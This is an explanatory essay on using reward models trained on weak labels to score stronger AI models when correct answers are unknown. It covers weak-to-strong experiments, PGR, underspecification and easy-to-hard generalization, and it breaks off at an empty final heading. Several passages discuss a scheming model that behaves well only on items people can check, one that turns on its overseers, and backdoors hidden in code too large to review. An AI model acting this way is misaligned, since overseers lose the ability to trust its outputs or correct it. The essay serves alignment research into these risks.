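# Scoring strong AI models with reward models trained on weak labels when the right answers are unknown

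## How a reward model trained on weak labels scores a stronger model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, higher for a better response. AI companies use reward models because people cannot read everything a language model writes. People compare responses to tens of thousands of prompts, and a network trained to predict their choices then scores new responses. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it works well as long as the people can tell a good response from a bad one. When the language model becomes better at the task than they are, their labels contain mistakes, nobody has better labels to replace them, and the reward model's scores may or may not reflect which responses are correct.

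A scorer is a model that judges another model's outputs. Reward models and classifiers are both scorers. A classifier sorts items into classes, such as safe and unsafe, and gives each class a probability. The ground truth for an item is its correct label, which someone has established independently of the scorer. Weak labels come from a supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, that is less accurate than the more capable "strong" model could be.

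### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs: two responses to the same prompt, and a record of which one the labeller preferred. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. In the form that Nathan Lambert gives in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), if response A has score a and response B has score b, then

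P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and the probability that A beats B is 1/1.22, or 0.82. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the response the labeller chose. It is 0.20 if the labeller picked A and 1.70 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the network until the average penalty over all the pairs stops falling.

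Only the gap between two scores matters, so responses scoring 102 and 100.5 give the same 0.82 probability that the first is preferred as any other pair 1.5 apart. A score of 2.0 means that whoever supplied the labels would probably prefer the response to a lower-scoring one to the same prompt. It doesn't mean that the response is correct or safe, since one dangerous program can score higher than another. A classifier is a more natural tool for yes-or-no questions, though its probabilities also come from somebody's labels.

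*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two numbers counts, and the labels do not depend on which annotator gave them. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce the cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a more general preference model to address this. But even if the labellers' preferences satisfied all four assumptions, the reward model could still be wrong about every hard item because the labellers were wrong about them.

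Turning a pretrained language model into a scorer requires few changes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the subject's standard experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the last layer of pretrained language models, which predicts the next word. The new layer outputs one number for a reward model or two for a classifier. The other layers are unchanged at the start of training, so the scorer begins with what the language model learned from its pretraining text.

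### A small scorer or a strong one

Two different arrangements fit the description "a scorer with weak labels judges a strong model", and people run them together.

A small reward model trained on the labels has only its own abilities to use when it scores the outputs of a much larger model. If it cannot follow a long proof, training it on more labeled long proofs will probably teach it little beyond what convincing proofs look like.

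In the strong-scorer arrangement, the large model gets the new final layer, trains on the weak labels and then scores outputs, perhaps those of a copy of itself. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, describes this version in his post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. People label preferences, the most powerful available model learns to be a reward model from those labels, and the company then trains its agents with that reward model. The hope that a scorer might judge better than its labellers rests almost entirely on this arrangement, because it is the only one in which the scorer has more ability than the labels reflect. "Weak" describes the labels and the supervisor behind them, so the scorer can be the strongest model available.

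The two arrangements also fail differently. A small scorer may lack the ability to judge the answers, while a strong scorer may have that ability but not use it to answer the question people intended.

### The three-model experiment

Nobody can yet run a test in which people supervise a model far more capable than they are and then look up the right answers. OpenAI's 2023 announcement *Weak-to-strong generalization* proposes an analogy in which a small model stands in for the fallible human and the tasks have known answers. In the accompanying paper, Burns and colleagues built this setup from three models.

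The first is the weak supervisor, a small model that trains on ground truth. For their language tasks the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Those predictions, errors included, are the weak labels. The strong student is a large model that trains only on them. The strong ceiling is a model of the same size as the student that trains on ground truth, and its accuracy stands for what the large model could do if somebody had the right labels to give it. All three then take the same test. With invented accuracies:

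| Model | Size | Trains on | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Small | Ground truth | 60% |
| Strong student | Large | Weak labels | 72% |
| Strong ceiling | Large | Ground truth | 80% |

The summary figure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak) = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

The student has recovered 60 percent of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own ceiling. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches its ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

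PGR is easy to misread as accuracy, but the student in the table still gets 28 items in 100 wrong. The ratio also becomes unstable when teacher and ceiling are close together, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5 percent and another of −1,315.4 percent. Accuracy only runs from 0 to 100 percent, so values this extreme can only arise when teacher and ceiling are at most a few points apart. The paper sensibly reports plain differences in accuracy as well.

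All three accuracies require ground truth on the test items, and the ceiling also requires it for training. PGR therefore can't be computed when the right answers are unknown.

What counts as ground truth varies with the task. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, along with chess puzzles and the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In a chess puzzle, the ground truth is the best move, but in the ChatGPT data it is whichever response a human labeller preferred. A student that reached its ceiling on the ChatGPT data would predict human preferences very well, but it might not be right where the humans are wrong.

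Researchers still use this design. Le and colleagues apply it to reward models, with a teacher of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student of eight billion in one of their two model families. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion, which judges chat responses, mathematical solutions and computer code. These models are small by 2026 standards. The OpenAI team used the GPT-4 family and covered seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

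### Why a student might surpass its teacher

In theory, a student trained on weak labels should not outperform its supervisor. The labels in these experiments are usually probabilities. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.6 to response A being better, a student that also assigns 0.6 incurs a penalty of about 0.67 on that pair, while a student that assigns 0.9 incurs 0.98. When A is better, the training objective therefore penalizes the student for being more confident in the right answer than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, fitting such labels should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

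A reward model might become more accurate than the weak labels it is trained on because of what it learned in pretraining. In learning to predict text, a large language model has probably formed internal representations of many of the things people care about, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a program does what its user asked. If so, the labels only need to identify which of these existing concepts the reward model should use to score answers.

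Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements true or false and gets about 600 right. A student model trained on these labels could learn to say whether each statement is true, which would match about 600 labels. To match more, it has to find a pattern in the roughly 400 mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the truthful rule is the best fit, even though it disagrees with about 40 percent of the labels. If the supervisor tends to mark long, confident statements as true, a rule that copies this tendency can fit the labels better, but it repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. Which rule the student learns depends on how easily it can learn each one after pretraining and on how long it is trained.

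So the student can beat its teacher only if it fits the teacher's labels less closely than it could. EleutherAI, a research group that has tried to reproduce and extend the experiment, says the effect depends on the student not being too good at minimizing its prediction error. That is an odd condition to rely on, because ordinary progress in machine learning consists largely of reducing that error.

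The argument from pretraining is also an intuition so far. OpenAI's researchers reason that a model able to write complicated code should "intuitively" also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains reward models on noisy labels for biological reasoning, likewise attributes students' advantage over their supervisors to better internal representations. This explanation is plausible, and students in the OpenAI experiments did usually outperform their teachers, though by much less on the reward-modelling data. But it doesn't establish that a given concept is present in the model or, separately, that it is the concept the labels pick out.

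This kind of training is usually called elicitation, which means getting a model to report or use what it already knows. The most important case, described by Leike, is getting the truth from a model about questions nobody can answer. His proposal is to train the model on questions people can answer, even if less accurately than the model could, and hope that it learns "truth" in general.

### What people would do with the scorer

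How accurate a scorer needs to be depends on the job, and the jobs differ a great deal.

The least demanding use of the scorer is as an oracle, where a person asks it questions by hand and decides what to do with the answers. The person asks few questions, can ask each one in several ways, and can ignore an answer that looks wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that an oracle could be useful even if it is not entirely robust, since researchers might use it to work out something better.

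A scorer used as a filter needs to be more reliable, because it decides automatically which outputs go through and no one reviews each decision. It may be a safety classifier that blocks dangerous responses, or a reward model that picks the best of several candidates, as in the rejection sampling described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where the selected responses become training data. Errors add up with volume. A classifier that catches 99 of every 100 dangerous outputs lets through 10 of every 1,000. Picking the top score out of many also favours responses that the scorer happens to overrate. Leike suggests using such a scorer for validation, to check a model trained by other means, and this use requires it to be roughly as reliable as a filter. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary investigation, and a miss leaves the developers no worse off than if they had not run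 the check, provided the check did not make them less careful.

The most demanding use of a scorer is as a training reward, where another model is trained to raise its scores. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, labellers compared responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reward model then rated new responses to another 31,000 prompts, and the language model was trained to raise those ratings. This training moves the responses away from anything the labellers saw, and pushing it hard can raise the score while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimization. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment stopped before this step and measured how accurately the student judged a fixed set of comparisons, so a high PGR there supports using the student as an oracle or a filter more than as a training reward.

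### A million lines of code

The OpenAI paper gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People cannot reliably judge whether the code does what they asked, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

In 2023 this was a thought experiment, but the volume, at least, is now real. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 doing much of the work. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he says the old code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. He estimated that rewriting it by hand would have taken a small team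 a full year. A press headline shared on a FreeBSD developers' forum put the new code at a million lines, merged all at once.

Bun is an easier case because its engineers can compare the new program with the old one. Suppose instead that a strong model has written a million lines for a new system, with no old program to compare them with, and someone has to decide whether to run it. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and could still miss a backdoor spread over a dozen distant files. Tests can miss faults that nobody thought to test for. So the developers collect security reviewers' verdicts on thousands of short programs, though some of the verdicts are wrong. They fine-tune their strongest model on these verdicts and give it the million lines, and it returns a probability of 0.97 that the code is safe.

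## The leap of faith stated as an argument

The developers with the million lines of code can measure how often their scorer is right about short programs, because people can determine the right answers for those. They have no such figure for million-line systems. If they run the code because the scorer did well on short programs, they are taking what Jan Leike calls a "leap of faith on generalization".

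The phrase "leap of faith" comes from *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which Leike posted when OpenAI's paper came out. He uses it to mean applying weak-to-strong training to tasks that people can't evaluate and have no ground truth for, and he writes that he is "not a fan". People taking the leap would have some evidence from other settings, and perhaps from a few rare cases that somebody checked at extreme cost. But Leike adds that superhuman models should be expected to understand when people are taking it, which makes it a natural moment for a model to turn on them.

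Scalable oversight uses methods such as AI-written critiques to help people judge a stronger model. Using the scorer only to validate a model trained this way makes the leap of faith smaller but doesn't remove it. Low scores are more useful than high ones here, because people can investigate a low score and may find the fault themselves. A high score is reassuring only if the scorer is accurate on these outputs, which nobody can measure.

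Leike has returned to the problem twice since then, after moving to Anthropic. In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described it as a yes-or-no question whose correct answer exists but cannot be obtained, such as whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He said that measurable progress on such questions seems impossible at first and becomes possible only with extra assumptions, for instance that people can supervise some other tasks. He called the most extreme approach "RLHF YOLO", which is to collect human preferences, train on them and hope for the best. He had been sceptical of it but thought researchers should run the experiment.

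In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but that the work was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced. He calls the problem unsolved for models whose output people can't understand, and he expects working on it to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

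### The premises

Leike's remarks amount to an argument with four premises:

1. People can measure a scorer's accuracy only on items whose correct labels they can establish.
2. They want the scorer for items whose correct labels they cannot establish, and these items differ systematically from the checkable ones.
3. Accuracy on the checkable items does not determine accuracy on the others.
4. The model may be able to tell which items are checkable.

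So people who trust the scorer on items they can't check are assuming that it generalizes to those items, without having measured its accuracy there.

Accuracy requires correct labels almost by definition, but it is easy to forget how much experiments depend on them. Burns and colleagues note that they compared their students with ground truth many times while improving their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Developers couldn't choose between methods this way on a task whose answers they can't check.

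The claim that the two groups of items differ is more open to dispute. A program is usually hard to check because it is long, its design is unfamiliar, or a fault in it would involve several distant files. Any of these could also make the scorer less accurate. But the AI safety researcher Ansh Radhakrishnan points out that fields where people can't check answers need not be harder than fields where they can. Designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at judging cryptography only because so much more work has gone into it. He would train AI systems in difficult fields where people can give good labels, and hope that the training carries over to a different field of similar difficulty. He guesses that this is easier than getting training to carry over to harder problems, though he expects people to need both eventually. If he is right,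 the gap between the two groups is narrower than it looks, but the subject still changes, and nobody can measure how much accuracy is lost as a result.

### Two scorers with the same record

Suppose a scorer has to give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items, and people can establish the correct answer for 800 of them. Scorers A and B do equally well on the 800 but not on the rest:

| | 800 checkable items | 200 uncheckable items | All 1,000 items |
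|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 760 right (95%) | 180 right (90%) | 940 right (94%) |
| Scorer B | 760 right (95%) | 80 right (40%) | 840 right (84%) |

The people choosing between A and B have only the column for the 800 items. They can conclude only that each scorer's overall accuracy is between 76 percent, if it is wrong about every uncheckable item, and 96 percent, if it is right about all of them. Checking more items of the same kind would measure the 95 percent more precisely, but even with 80,000 checkable items, accuracy on the other 200 could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

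Anyone who runs both scorers will see them disagree on at least 100 of the 200 items, so at least one scorer is doing badly there, but they can't tell which. With only scorer B, they wouldn't get even that warning. The overall figure of 84 percent also makes B look too good, since the 200 items are the ones people needed a scorer for.

Real models can score alike on ordinary test sentences and very differently on others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, they scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers also tested them on pairs such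 as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the same words appear but neither sentence follows from the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

This is usually called underspecification. The training data do not determine which of many equally good-looking models training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found it in image classifiers, including large ones, and in two medical imaging models designed for real-world use.

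Reward models have the same problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. This is weaker evidence than the BERT result, because several of the summaries may have been about equally good, but it does show that the preference data didn't determine which one to pick.

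Repeating the fine-tuning may not expose the problem either. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds and did about equally well in pretraining. After fine-tuning on one task, their accuracy on unfamiliar items ranged from 7 to 50 percent, though the models that never generalized fitted the familiar items as well as those that did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, and most gave similar results every time, whether good or bad. Developers who retrained a scorer from one pretrained model and got the same verdicts each time could easily mistake the consistency for accuracy.

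### Why unlabelled items cannot settle it

The uncheckable items are not completely unknown. The developers can read them, count them and see what confidence the scorer reports on each. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this is not enough in general. Suppose people know everything about the checkable items and their labels, and have an unlimited supply of uncheckable items without labels. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the uncheckable items only if what they know, plus whatever they assume, fixes a unique value for

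p(label | item)

on those items, meaning the probability of each label given the item. The reason is simple. Keep every item and every verdict the same, but imagine that the correct answers to the 200 are different. The scorer's accuracy changes, and nothing the developers can observe does. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier. To grade the scorer, people would already need to know how to answer the questions.

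Some assumptions do make the calculation possible. Under "covariate shift", the mix of items changes but the correct label for any given item does not, and every kind of item in the new set also occurs in the checkable set. People can then reweight the results from the checkable set to match the new mix. If long programs make up 10 percent of the checkable set and 50 percent of the new one, each result on a long program counts five times as much. Reweighting can't help if the new set contains million-line programs and the checkable set has none.

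In practice, accuracy estimates made without labels often come close. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's own confidence. If a scorer is right about 95 percent of the checkable items, the method finds the confidence level that 95 percent of those items exceed, say 0.70. If 170 of the 200 new items also exceed 0.70, it predicts an accuracy of 85 percent. Across a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the researchers could establish this only because they had correct labels for the new datasets, and they say that their method must fail on some kinds of shift. Developers who use it on uncheckable items therefore have to assume that the estimate is accurate, instead of assuming that the scorer is. Burns and colleagues list how to reliably estimate generalization error without labels as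 an open question.

### If the model can tell which items are checkable

Scorer B could be entirely honest and still be wrong about 120 items. The argument is weaker if the model can tell where people are able to check. A 40-line program with a known fault looks like a test, while a million-line system about to go into use does not. Radhakrishnan expects that AI systems will probably be able to distinguish fields that are easy to evaluate from the fields people care about. A scheming model, one that pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, could then behave well in the fields that are easy to evaluate and cause problems in the ones people care about.

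This makes a good record weaker evidence. Suppose the developers think there is a 10 percent chance that their scorer is scheming, and it then scores 95 percent on the 800 items. If an honest scorer and a scheming one would both have scored 95 percent, the chance of scheming is still 10 percent, and testing 8,000 more items of the same kind would not change that.

The OpenAI plan largely assumes this problem away. Burns and colleagues suppose that pretrained models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals, and so will not deceive anyone before further training. They say they don't consider this assumption valid by default and that researchers should test it. In his 2024 talk, Leike offered a partial reply for trained models. He argued that a model waiting for a rare opportunity must use some of its capacity on every task to check whether the opportunity has come, so it has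 less capacity left for plotting if developers get it to apply all its abilities to the task. That might help, but recognizing an opportunity could take little capacity for a very capable model. Radhakrishnan finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, although he doesn't think this rules them out.

### Problems that look similar

Random mistakes in the labels are much easier to deal with than mistakes that depend on the item. If three labellers are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is right 89.6 percent of the time, and more labellers would do better still. Students can average out random mistakes too. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, a student trained on them was far more accurate than the labels. But if an invalid proof is persuasive enough to convince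 all three labellers, the majority is wrong, and a hundred more labellers of the same ability probably won't correct it.

Ordinary distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data, and its effect can usually be measured by paying for new labels. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier developed elsewhere can ask its own radiologists to label a few hundred images and check the classifier against them. Garg and colleagues call this the straightforward solution, but look for others because new labels are expensive. In the leap of faith, nobody can provide the right answers to check against. Leike says in a footnote to his original post that generalizing from training to deployment is quite different from generalizing from weak labels, though similar techniques could apply to both.

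Tasks that are hard to do but easy to verify require no leap of faith. Finding the factors of a large number can take enormous computation, but multiplying them to check takes almost none. Some work is only partly easy to verify. The developers can run the million-line program to see whether it produces the right invoices, but running it doesn't establish that it has no backdoor. They should test the invoices directly, but they need the scorer to check for a backdoor.

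Questions of value may have no correct answer. Whether a blunt reply is better than a tactful one could depend entirely on who is judging. In that case a scorer's accuracy is undefined rather than unknown, and nobody could fill in the table for scorers A and B. Leike admits that many of the tasks he has in mind are fuzzy and may lack one crisp answer. The argument here applies to questions that do have an answer, such as whether the code contains a backdoor. Comparisons between responses often combine a factual question with a matter of taste, and a single score doesn't separate them.

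### Objections

One could object that all induction requires the same leap of faith. Engineers test a sample of steel and trust the rest of the batch, and doctors prescribe a drug to people who were not in the trial. Nobody can prove that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, so there seems to be no reason to hold scorers to a higher standard.

The objection is right that proof isn't required. But engineers can pick their sample at random, so the tested steel doesn't differ systematically from the rest. The 800 items were chosen because people could check them, and that may be related to how well the scorer does on them. Mistakes about steel and drugs also tend to come to light, because a beam cracks or patients fall ill and people revise their view. A scorer could be wrong about an uncheckable item for years without anyone noticing. Steel also doesn't behave differently when someone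 is testing it, as an AI model might. The objection holds where these differences are absent. Trusting a scorer to judge a random selection of ordinary chat responses, whose faults users will soon report, requires no more faith than trusting the steel.

A more specific reason for optimism is that truth may be a natural concept that a model already has from pretraining, and the scorer could apply it to uncheckable items as well as checkable ones. Burns and colleagues state a version of this as an assumption and offer some evidence for it. They used ground truth to train a simple classifier on the internal activations of pretrained models, and it averaged 72 percent accuracy on a set of language tasks. The same kind of classifier reached 78 percent on models fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82 percent for models fully fine-tuned on ground truth. So weak labels made the right answers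 easier to read from the model's activations, although the researchers still used ground truth to train the classifier that found them.

Even if a model has a concept, training may not pick it out. The 100 copies of BERT began with identical pretrained weights, so they all started with whatever grasp of sentence structure those weights contained, yet some used it far more than others. When the concept is truth, training could also pick out a rival concept, what the labellers would say, which fits the weak labels at least as well. The natural-concept view may be correct, and if so it would justify a great deal of trust, but at present it is a hypothesis about the very generalization in question.

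Others would avoid a large leap by taking small steps. Leike estimated, in what he called an educated guess, that the methods need to reach models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one. Weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, another factor of 10 to 100 might come from judging work being easier than doing it, and scalable oversight might cover the rest. In 2026 he put the case differently, arguing that people only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can read its work because alignment research is their own field, he argued, and the system can then take on the harder problem.

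This reply is the most convincing, since people might not need a leap at all for the step Leike describes. It gets weaker as the steps continue. If each scorer in a chain keeps 99 percent of the previous one's accuracy, the tenth keeps 90 percent of the original accuracy. At 95 percent a step, the tenth keeps only 60 percent. Once the steps have gone beyond what people can check, nobody can measure how much accuracy each one loses. Equal increases in computing power may also produce unequal increases in ability. Leike notes that a model able to match human researchers at every relevant task would probably far exceed them at some. He also counts alignment research among the hard, fuzzy tasks on which his team had made little progress during 2025.

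The remaining objection, that a few expert checks would be enough, is correct for scorers A and B. If a panel of experts could settle 20 of the 200 items, chosen at random, A would on average be right on about 18 of them and B on about 8. A rule that accepts any scorer with at least 14 right would be wrong about either one less than 1 percent of the time. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar point for classifiers that return a shortlist of possible labels. In general, no number of unlabelled items from the new setting can show how long the shortlists need to be, but a set of labelled items can. Their result also implies that halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

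Twenty checks are too few when failures are rare. If a scorer misses one backdoor in every 1,000 programs, a random sample of 20 has about a 2 percent chance of including one. The experts must also be able to determine the right answer for every item in the sample. If they can do this only for the 20 easiest items, those 20 join the 800, and the scorer's accuracy on the other 180 remains unknown.

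## What experiments with known answers show

People most need reward models for questions whose right answers are unknown, but nobody can measure a reward model's accuracy on those questions. The evidence for trusting it there comes from experiments on questions with known answers. A good result shows that a training method worked on those questions with those models. Anyone who wants to use the method to score a million-line program still has to argue that the program resembles the test questions in the ways that affect the reward model's accuracy.

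### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels with no further help, and the results differed greatly across three kinds of task. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20 percent of the performance gap (PGR) even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a PGR of 10 percent means the student is right 62 percent of the time.

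The ChatGPT data are the closest of the three to a scorer's actual job, and they gave the worst result. The researchers listed the reason as an open question.

They then improved the language results with an auxiliary confidence loss. This is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. Its effect is to replace the weak label with a blend:

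target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is a weight. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stays there.

Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 0.4 probability of being safe and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.4. If α is 0.75 and the cutoff rounds 0.8 up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes slightly more confident that the program is safe.

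The extra term helped most when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, where it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. In the earlier example, where the supervisor is 60 percent accurate and a student trained on correct labels is 80 percent accurate, that would raise the student's accuracy from 65 to 76 percent. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than without it, and on some datasets it made little difference or lowered performance.

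The formula does not use the correct answer. If the program in the example is unsafe, the supervisor was leaning toward the right answer, and the formula pushes the student further toward the wrong one. The method helps when the student's own leanings are right more often than the labels they override. That was evidently true on these language tasks, but the researchers know this only because they had the correct answers.

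Bootstrapping tests whether people could supervise much stronger models through a series of small steps instead of one large one. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still. In chess, where students learned well from supervisors near their own size, using two intermediate models improved results substantially, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. This is discouraging for plans to build a chain of reward models, though the experiments tested a simple version of the idea.

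Reward modelling did improve when the student was first trained on the text of the conversations and responses, without labels showing which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training.

These results could be too optimistic because the students may have seen the answers in pretraining. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly includes simple science questions like those in the tests, written by people who knew the answers. A future model could not have learned things no human knows this way, so that knowledge might be harder to elicit. To test whether students need this earlier exposure, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had seen no category labels in pretraining. The student reached 64.2 percent,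 against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, which is a PGR of 41.5 percent. So students can outperform their teachers without having seen the answers in pretraining, at least in image classification.

### Where the right answers came in

The student in these experiments never trains on the right answers, but the researchers have them and can unintentionally let them influence the result.

Known answers can affect a result through the decision about when to stop training. A student that trains for too long on weak labels starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes, so its true accuracy can rise and then fall. Burns and colleagues measured how much better the students would have done if training had stopped when their true accuracy peaked. For reward models, the gain was around 5 percentage points of PGR. For language tasks, it was 15 points compared with the end of training, and 10 points compared with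 stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. They call this cheating and don't propose it as a method. But a developer who checks a small labelled test set during training to decide when to stop is doing the same thing, and the resulting figure doesn't apply to a task without a labelled test set.

Less obviously, the team also needed the right answers to find out which methods worked. The confidence loss did best on language tasks, bootstrapping in chess, and the extra text training in reward modelling. The team also tried about ten other ideas, including adding noise to the labels and averaging the model's weights over training, and most gave little or no improvement. Because the team held back some language tasks, there is good reason to think the confidence loss works on others of the same sort. But a developer with an unlabelled task still can't tell whether it is more like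 the language tests or more like the ChatGPT data, where a different method did best.

Even the confidence loss relies on information about the right answers. It sets the cutoff for rounding the student's predictions so that exactly half of each batch counts as true. Half is the right share because the researchers had balanced the datasets, dropping examples of the more common class wherever it made up over 55 percent. To do that, they had to know each example's class. They say this balancing step made little difference in most cases but a significant difference in a few, and they recommend estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions when the data is unbalanced.

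The cutoff matters a good deal for the million-line program, because perhaps one such program in 1,000 contains a backdoor. A cutoff that treats half of all programs as unsafe would push the scorer towards hundreds of false alarms per 1,000 programs. A cutoff based on the security reviewers' verdicts would carry over whatever share of backdoors the reviewers missed. Simpler versions of the confidence loss gave bad results when one class was much more common than the other.

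PGR also doesn't compare the student with the same model before it was trained on weak labels. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors ended up less accurate than the pretrained model they started from. A student can therefore beat its teacher, and get a positive PGR, even though training on the weak labels made it worse.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Developers could avoid weak labels by training only on items that people can label reliably. The security reviewers would label short programs, where they are nearly always right, and skip the long ones. Developers would hope that the resulting scorer is also right about hard items, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization.

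Early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. The models often did about as well as models trained on the hard questions. Hard questions are also more expensive to label, and their labels contain more mistakes, so the researchers argue that collecting easy questions can be the better choice even when only performance on hard ones matters.

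Zhiqing Sun and colleagues tested reward models specifically in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained the reward models on the three easiest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used them to score solutions to problems from the two hardest levels. The scores were good enough to pick out better solutions and to serve as a reward for training a model to write solutions. This is about as close as an experiment with known answers gets to scoring a strong model when the right answers are unknown.

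The OpenAI paper has a less encouraging result in an appendix. The chess website Lichess gives its puzzles difficulty ratings based on how often human players solve them. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. They then tested the models on puzzles of every difficulty and, separately, on those rated 2,000 or more. Fine-tuning improved performance over the whole range, but on the hard puzzles the models did about as well as they had without it, or slightly worse. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, but disappeared as the puzzles got harder still.

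In chess, easy-to-hard generalization failed on the hardest problems, even though the average made it look successful. Those are the problems people can't check when the answers are unknown. The developers could test their scorer on programs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lines and find that accuracy holds up at each length. That would be real evidence, but accuracy may still drop on programs too long for people to check.

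The result also depends on how "hard" is defined. For the language tasks, which have no difficulty ratings, the researchers counted an item as easy if small models consistently got it right. Training on easy items alone generally gave lower accuracy than training on harder items as well, even though every label was correct. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to judge which questions were harder, training on the easiest 30 or 50 percent worked very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, and some long questions are easy for a small model because they supply more context. If some of the items rated easy were actually hard, the experiment was a weaker test than it appeared to be.

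The mathematics and science results don't cover questions nobody can answer. Even the hardest problems in these tests have an answer key, and the models learned from text about similar problems. The easy examples may have done little more than show the models what kind of answer to give. That would be useful, since it is what elicitation is meant to do, but it works only when the model already has the knowledge it needs.

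### Automated researchers

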